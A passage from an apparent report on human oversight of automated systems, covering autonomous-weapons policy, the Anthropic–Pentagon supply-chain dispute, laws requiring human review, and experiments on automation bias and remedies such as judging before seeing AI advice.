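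"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a looser standard than meaningful human control. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. Suppose a commander checks that there are no civilians in a valley, judges an attack lawful, and launches a weapon that will search the valley for tanks for an hour. Twenty minutes later, a line of refugees enters the valley. The commander has exercised her judgement, perhaps very well, but whether she has meaningful control depends on whether the weapon responds to the refugees, or whether she can find out about them and call it off.

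In practice, the two standards are closer than this example suggests. The directive also requires weapons to keep to the time and area that the commander intended, and to break off or ask for further instructions if they can't. But the Pentagon decides how much judgement is "appropriate" for each weapon, and it isn't clear which weapons the policy covers. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

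American military doctrine may be moving away from having a human in the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The principles include an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. They also include a warning that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

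No treaty yet requires meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

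The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement that leaves a binding treaty possible.

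### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and its supplier Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over the related question of who may limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

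In August, a federal court in California struck down one version of the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one, under a different statute that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", with or without hostile intent. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery.

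ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The judges thought the case depended on what the company does, not why. Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed and asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed this request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

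Both rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, not how much human control a weapon needs. But the dispute raises a problem for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that a system can be under meaningful control because it responds to its designers' reasons. Anthropic built its own limits into Claude, and the Pentagon regarded those limits as a threat to its control. Anyone who thinks elected governments should set the rules for war has some reason to side with the Pentagon, even if they share Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons. The opposing argument is that "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and there is still little law on autonomous weapons.

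### Which laws require evidence that review works

The five main texts differ in the evidence they require.

| Text | Main duty concerning the person | Evidence required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Real influence on the decision, if the organisation wants to avoid the rule | No measure of errors caught | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Meaningful involvement, for the same purpose | No measure of errors caught | Main provisions in force since February 2026 |
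| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | Tests of the system and an assessment of the oversight it needs | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | A human decides on suspensions and dismissals, and can override the software | An evaluation of the decisions' effects at least every two years | Four countries met the deadline |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force | Realistic tests of the weapon | President ordered an update in June 2026 |

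None of the five expressly requires an organisation to show what share of wrong outputs its reviewers catch. Under the AI Act, providers must test their systems against measures they choose in advance. Those measures could include how well the overseer finds errors, but providers can also test the software alone. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing before the military fields a weapon. Such tests may reveal that operators misread a screen or react too late, but they are mainly meant to show that the weapon behaves as its commanders intend.

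The Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring evidence from ordinary use. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in the regular evaluation and give them the results. But the evaluation covers the effects of decisions and needn't measure the reviewers' performance. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 couriers in a year, 50 of them ask for a review, and the reviewers reverse 20 suspensions. If the reversals were right, the platform has learned that at least 20 suspensions were wrong. It knows almost nothing about the other 950 couriers, some of whom may have found other work or assumed that a complaint was pointless. The directive doesn't require the platform to check even a sample of their suspensions.

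## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

Experimenters usually measure automation bias by deliberately giving participants wrong automated advice. For example, they might show a radiologist a scan of a healthy breast with a software note suggesting cancer, and see whether the radiologist agrees.

Agreement with software doesn't by itself show automation bias, because people also misread some scans without it. Suppose 30 per cent of radiologists see cancer in a cancer-free scan when they read it unaided, and 50 per cent do when the software suggests it. The wrong advice accounts for only 20 of those 50 percentage points, so an experimenter who reported the full 50 per cent as bias would overstate it by a factor of two and a half. Agreement with correct advice is even less informative, since a perfect radiologist would agree with all of it.

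Experimenters compare aided judgements with unaided ones. They can randomly assign some people to work without the software, or have each person judge the same cases twice, first alone and then with advice, and count how often wrong advice leads them to reverse a correct judgement. Medical researchers call this accepting a "negative consultation". People asked twice sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, so experimenters also need some people to judge the cases twice without advice to measure how often this happens.

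### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Much of this research goes back to *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. Half the students had a computer aid that prompted them. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

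There were 100 of these events. The aid gave no prompt on six of them and a wrong instruction on another six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unprompted events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, says that nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six and only one followed none.

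Even so, the students with the aid did better overall.

| Type of event | Number | Average correct with aid | Average correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where the aid failed (the six is inferred from the unaided group's other figures). This balance depends on the experimenters' decision to make the aid fail on 12 events in 100. If the students had kept behaving in the same way, they would have done better without the aid once it failed on more than about 20 in 100.

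The students underestimated how often the aid gave a prompt, guessing about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, according to Skitka's table of correlations, though her text describes the opposite relationship. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. They answered these questions after the session, so it is unclear whether the attitude caused the errors.

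Skitka repeated the test with another 144 students. Those briefed as usual followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, almost the same rate as before.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Another team found that 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25 per cent of those with paper checklists.

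### Failing to look, or trusting the computer over the gauge

A student who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking in what it showed, or may have seen that it was normal and believed the computer anyway. The first two are failures of attention, and only the third is deference to the computer. The difference matters for preventing the error, because making the gauge easier to see won't help someone who saw it and discounted it.

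Omission errors are mostly failures of attention, because a person can't defer to advice she hasn't received. But she may take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, which is closer to deference.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on poor monitoring and automation bias. They found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. The results from Skitka's students fit this account well, since the joystick needed their constant attention.

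But distraction can't be the whole explanation. In a simulation of an industrial process, participants first worked with an aid that was always right. The experimenters then took the aid away from some of them and made it wrong for others. Accuracy fell in both groups, but much further among those with the wrong aid, so being misled did more harm than losing help they had come to depend on.

### Doctors given wrong advice

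In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists categorised about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

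These are among the largest effects in the field, but only part of the gap comes from wrong suggestions harming the radiologists' performance. The rest comes from right suggestions improving it. Separating the two would require knowing how the radiologists categorised the same mammograms unaided.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans, both with and without AI advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half the remaining mistakes to automation bias. This amounts to fewer than two mistakes per hundred scans, while the AI reduced the total by about nine per hundred.

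*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, they repeated the estimates with predictions from a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others, so the researchers didn't plant any errors.

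With AI help, the experts' estimates were more accurate on average. Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. They counted a case as bias if an expert's unaided estimate was on the right side of the threshold, the AI's prediction was on the wrong side, and the expert then moved to the wrong side too. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or 7 per cent. They cite an earlier review that found rates of 6 to 11 per cent in other medical fields.

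The published 7 per cent is a share of all 560 aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled the expert. It therefore doesn't mean that experts resisted 93 per cent of the wrong advice. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, and unaided experts were right about those images 80 per cent of the time, wrong advice could have reversed only 112 correct judgements. The 38 reversals would then be about a third of those judgements.

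Some of the 38 reversals may not have been caused by the AI. An expert who estimates 27 per cent one week and 24 per cent two weeks later has crossed the threshold, perhaps only because the task is hard. Rosbach and colleagues didn't have the experts repeat the task unaided, so they can't say how often this happened.

The AI also led experts to correct 29 judgements that had been on the wrong side of the threshold. So when experts changed sides to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, even though their estimates improved on average. This is possible because an estimate can move ten points closer to the truth without crossing the threshold. The threshold would matter more to a laboratory deciding whether a sample is fit for sequencing.

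The experts did half the images in each round against a ten-second countdown.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements reversed by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversed cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its figure) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

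Time pressure didn't make reversals more common, but the experts relied on the AI significantly more and made larger errors when it misled them. The finding about larger errors is tentative because it rests on 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the experts' reliance on the AI as "anchoring", the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has just seen. The value of about 0.5 doesn't establish this by itself, because someone who receives an independent estimate as good as her own should usually move about halfway towards it. The experts also moved towards the AI's prediction when it was poor, although by less, which is better evidence of a problem. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

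### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

People's knowledge of AI may affect how they use its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

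Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. Participants with middling scores had a 25 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 per cent for those with the lowest scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI know enough to be impressed by it but too little to recognise its limits.

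This is plausible, but their main measure can't confirm it. Like an override rate, it doesn't separate responses to right and wrong advice, so the 16 per cent at the top could reflect good judgement or too much scepticism. A further analysis favours good judgement, at least among participants who had done badly in practice. In that group, those with more background in AI made better use of the AI's advice, with the accuracy of their changes rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as background increased.

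Knowledge of AI was also hard to measure at the top of the scale. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly, so high scores depend mostly on familiarity and experience.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They thought cadets might defer to AI more, because officers are under pressure to decide quickly, or less, because West Point teaches its students about AI and its responsible use. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain this, but say they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

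### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Most of these experiments used software that gives a category, a number or an instruction. A chatbot can also give reasons for its answer in fluent prose. Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton business school, tested the effect of such answers in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

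Participants who had a chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than those without one when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Those who consulted it adopted its wrong answers roughly four times in five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an answer with little scrutiny instead of using the chatbot to help them think.

The fall of 15 points is a better measure of the harm than the four-in-five figure, because some people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without any help. On these figures, people would score better without a chatbot only if it were wrong more than 60 per cent of the time. Surrendering to a fairly reliable chatbot may be sensible for someone who cares only about the score, though she gets no practice in solving such puzzles.

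### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion leads to the opposite error. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. One task involved forecasting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they seemed to forgive less readily than a person's.

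The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues also seemed reluctant to accept AI predictions that contradicted their own first estimate, whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to agreeing with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates. The same person can therefore be too sceptical of good advice and still accept some bad advice.

People may defer to advice whoever gives it, so a stricter definition of automation bias requires them to defer more to a computer than to a person. Skitka and her colleagues could not test for this, because they compared students who had a computer aid with students who had no help at all. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it in three experiments with about 2,850 people in the Netherlands and found no automation bias by this definition. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and were no more likely to follow it when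 it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in their second experiment, with both algorithmic and human advice. They did not find it in the third, which tested civil servants shortly after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence is still a danger, and an overall rate of agreement would hide it. An official who accepts 80 per cent of the software's warnings may be accepting nearly all those about one group and far fewer about another.

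The label on advice can also matter. In a 2026 experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, graders treated identical advice differently when it was labelled as coming from AI. Horowitz and Kahn found that the effect of the label depended on how they described the adviser. When they said the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst. When they said the adviser was still being trained, participants changed their answers more often for the AI, which suggests that people expect more from a partly trained AI than from a partly trained person.

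### What makes people accept or reject advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of experiments on people working with AI, combining 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. It appeared in decision tasks, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something.

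The result also depended on who was better at the task. When people were better, adding the AI tended to improve on their performance, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Accepting advice too readily can't explain this second pattern, because if the AI gives a complete answer and the person always accepts it, the pair does exactly as well as the AI. The pair does worse only if the person rejects right answers more often than she corrects wrong ones. Automation bias would cause the opposite problem, in which a person who is better than the AI gives up correct judgements because of its advice.

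As AI systems outperform people at more tasks, rejecting good advice could become the most common harmful error. Automation bias could still do harm, because the errors that remain in a very good system may be exactly the ones a person was there to catch. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed date from 2020 to 2023 and measured average performance, which counts a rare disaster and a trivial slip as one error each.

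A system's record also affects whether people accept its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' warning about complacency. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, by contrast, became reluctant to use a model after seeing its mistakes. Neither group matched its reliance well to the aid's accuracy.

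In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that automation bias depends on expertise, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of checking an answer, as well as on excessive trust and limited attention. They also warn that explanations meant to help people spot mistakes can increase misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced staff. A courier can check a single turn by looking at the road, but a whole route is harder to check, so she has more reason to accept it unexamined.

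### Error rates, stakes and short sessions

The rates in these experiments don't carry over directly to workplaces, partly because researchers include far more errors than most people would tolerate in a real tool. Dratsch and colleagues' supposed AI was wrong on 30 per cent of the main set of mammograms. If a tool in a real clinic is wrong once in 200 cases, and staff follow 65 per cent of its wrong advice, as Skitka's students did, it will lead them to make an error about once in 300 cases. But if the tool is wrong that rarely, staff may stop checking and follow nearly all of its wrong advice. An experiment with frequent errors could therefore overstate how many decisions go wrong in practice and understate how readily people accept wrong advice.

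The stakes are usually low as well. The West Point cadets could earn 0.1 per cent of their course points by completing a survey that took about 12 minutes, and misidentifying an aircraft harmed no one. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, or make them more afraid of being blamed for overruling a machine. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false warning give some reason to doubt that professional training alone solves the problem, but they too knew they were in a simulator.

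Experiments also end before habits have much time to form. Skitka's students spent a little over an hour on the main task, and Rosbach and colleagues' experts made 20 estimates with the AI. Over months of use, staff might learn where a system tends to fail and overrule it more skilfully. They might also lose the ability to judge a case without it, as Bainbridge feared. Researchers who test people for an afternoon would see neither change.

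## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

Researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance, the habit of accepting automated advice even when it is wrong, by changing when people see the advice, what they see with it, and what they gain by checking it. They have tested few of these remedies in controlled experiments with professionals.

### Judging a case before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means making people form their own judgement before they see the automated advice. They should then notice when the software disagrees with them, and may look at the problem again. If they see the software's answer first, they may never work out their own.

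Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reported an early positive result. They asked 199 people online to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate.

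Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. Only answering first guarantees an independent judgement, since a person can wait or click without thinking. The table shows the results for picking the right ingredient to replace.

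| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct on meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter. But on the meals the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI, and their accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a simple delay.

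Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those people got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. But the other participants also got much better at picking the ingredient to remove.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, ran a randomised trial to test the effect of judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. The 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half judged each recording, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change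 their answer. The other half saw the recommendation before they heard the recording.

The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation tests, but they had set its recommendations to be right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then for 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent in later blocks. Participants' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The recordings hadn't become harder, since the unaided answers of participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendations stayed about as accurate throughout. From the second block onwards, participants were less accurate with the AI than this unaided baseline.

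Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so participants who rejected a recommendation were always right. The group that judged first was right 52 per cent of the time, which means it accepted 48 per cent of the wrong recommendations. The group that saw the AI first was right 65 per cent of the time and accepted 35 per cent.

This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The difference in how the two groups' results changed over the four blocks was statistically significant, but the gap in the last block was little more than one recording per person. Individual scores varied so much that a gap this large between two groups of 24 would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, and this may have affected the groups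 differently. Over the whole trial, the two groups were about equally accurate, though the trial could have missed a small benefit from judging first.

One possible reason is that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, although these were no less accurate. This was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor thinks she is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. She would expect to disagree with it on about 22 recordings in 100, and to be right on only three of those. Judging first shows her each disagreement, but as long as she believes the 96 per cent figure, she should still usually accept the AI's answer.

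Few participants realised that the figure no longer applied. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to notice such a decline because they can monitor results across many cases. They also suggest that judging first, though it takes longer, could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, but the trial didn't test this.

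### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation meant to help people notice faulty reasoning can make them less likely to notice it if they take its presence as a sign that the system is competent and don't examine it. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants could have compared the list with the photograph and seen that the main source of carbohydrate was missing from the list. Yet people who were immediately shown this explanation were right about only 8 per cent of the meals the AI got wrong.

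Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice based on effort. If a person has to read a passage to answer a question, and the AI's explanation takes just as long to read, checking the explanation saves her no effort, so she may as well do the task herself or accept the AI's answer. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if checking it is much easier than doing the task.

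One study used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. In further experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" take more effort to follow than a highlighted path.

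The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A real system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and if that explanation is easy to read, it may only make the answer more convincing. The participants were also online workers solving puzzles, not professionals making decisions in their own field.

A courier could use a list of predicted arrival times to spot a parcel that will be late. The list wouldn't help her much in spotting a needlessly long route, because she would still have to compare the route with the alternatives herself.

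### Direct answers, hints and help on request

How a system gives help may affect how well people notice its later mistakes. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate for themselves. This reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance.

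Spatola's article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is substantial, a short trial of a new tool could mislead an employer. In the first few weeks, staff would work faster and the tool might make few mistakes, so the employer would see the benefit of direct answers before the drawback. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can detect failures after repeated use of a system. Giving hints instead of answers is slower, since people take longer to work something out than to accept an answer.

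INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes an experiment that found a related effect on learning among chess students. All the students received AI tips at moments chosen by the training platform, and some could also press a button to ask for help at any time. After 12 weeks, those with the button had improved by 30 per cent, and those without it by 64 per cent. Students with the button knew that they were relying on it too much, but used it more and more. The experiment did not test whether students could spot bad advice, though people who learn less will presumably find this harder.

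This doesn't contradict the meal experiment, in which one of the designs meant to make people think was a button they had to press for help. The two buttons replaced different things. In the meal experiment, the alternative was to show advice on every question, so a button could only reduce the amount of help. The chess students already received occasional tips, and the button let them get more. A designer who wants people to keep thinking should probably pay more attention to how much they do before help arrives than to who decides when it arrives.

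### Rewards, accountability and practice

If over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, people should check more carefully when being right is worth more to them. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in a maze experiment with 114 people, who relied less on wrong suggestions as the payment for correct answers rose.

Shaw and Nave, whose work on "cognitive surrender" used reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, tried a stronger version. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, 450 people took part, and half of them received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. With the bonus and feedback, the share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent, but they still accepted more than half of it.

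The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed. Instant feedback is also hard to provide at work. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer. If the hospital had a way to verify the software's answer immediately, it would have little need for a radiologist to check it.

Accountability is a cheaper incentive. Students in a flight simulator showed less automation bias when Skitka and her colleagues held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. More recently, iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* described six experiments with more than 1,300 people, which traced the failure to check AI output to a lack of accountability for monitoring it.

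The effect of accountability on over-reliance depends on what people have to explain. If a courier has to explain every departure from the computed route but never has to explain following a bad one, accountability will encourage over-reliance.

Another possible remedy is to have people practise on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Everyone in the maze experiments practised with the AI before the main task and learned immediately when it had made a mistake, yet many still accepted wrong suggestions later. Because every participant had this practice, the experiments can't show whether it reduced over-reliance.

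### Displayed confidence and planted errors

A system can also display its level of confidence in its advice. In one version of the meal experiment, a message gave the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. People who saw this message showed no statistically significant improvement over people who saw only the explanation. A confidence figure is useful only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong, and a malfunctioning system may not detect its own fault. The 96 per cent figure in the heart-sound trial illustrates the risk of showing a system's past accuracy instead, because such a figure can go out of date without anyone noticing.

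Some recent proposals focus on the reviewer's job. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) suggests planting errors among the cases that staff review, much like Zerilli and colleagues' catch trials, and setting thresholds at which the software must hand over the decision. In a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, discussed by Harvard D3, professional recruiters put in less effort when they had a better AI. Planted errors could counteract this tendency by making a good system look less reliable than it is. But they would also give reviewers a reason to distrust its good advice and take up part of their time with invented cases. Neely cites no test of planted errors.

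Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues used these requests and research on job design to develop twelve recommendations for the screens that reviewers use. The recommendations are plausible, and bored or frustrated reviewers probably miss more errors. But participants described what they needed and sketched screens on paper, so the workshops don't show that such screens would help anyone catch more errors.

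### Rejecting right advice along with wrong advice

Remedies that make people more sceptical may also lead them to reject correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Cognitive forcing could make this worse by ensuring they have a first impression to defend.

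In the meal experiment, the two effects almost cancelled out. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. The published averages imply that on the rest, people who saw its advice immediately picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for people with the forcing designs. Forcing added 19 percentage points on the meals the AI got wrong and took away about five on the others, for a net gain of about one point across all meals.

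That balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been wrong about only one meal in 20, and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered their overall accuracy by almost four points. On these rough figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and many organisations wouldn't buy a system that bad. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a better system if accepting a wrong recommendation does far more damage than rejecting a right one, as when the software misses a cancer that a second scan would have found.

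A trial that reports only how often people accept wrong advice can't reveal this trade-off. A participant who rejected every recommendation without listening to any recordings would have scored 100 per cent in the last block of the heart-sound trial but 10 per cent in the first. A useful trial separately reports how often people accept right and wrong advice, with and without the remedy, and includes a group that works without the system. Its advice is also wrong about as often as the real system's, or it gives readers enough information to recalculate the result for a different error rate.

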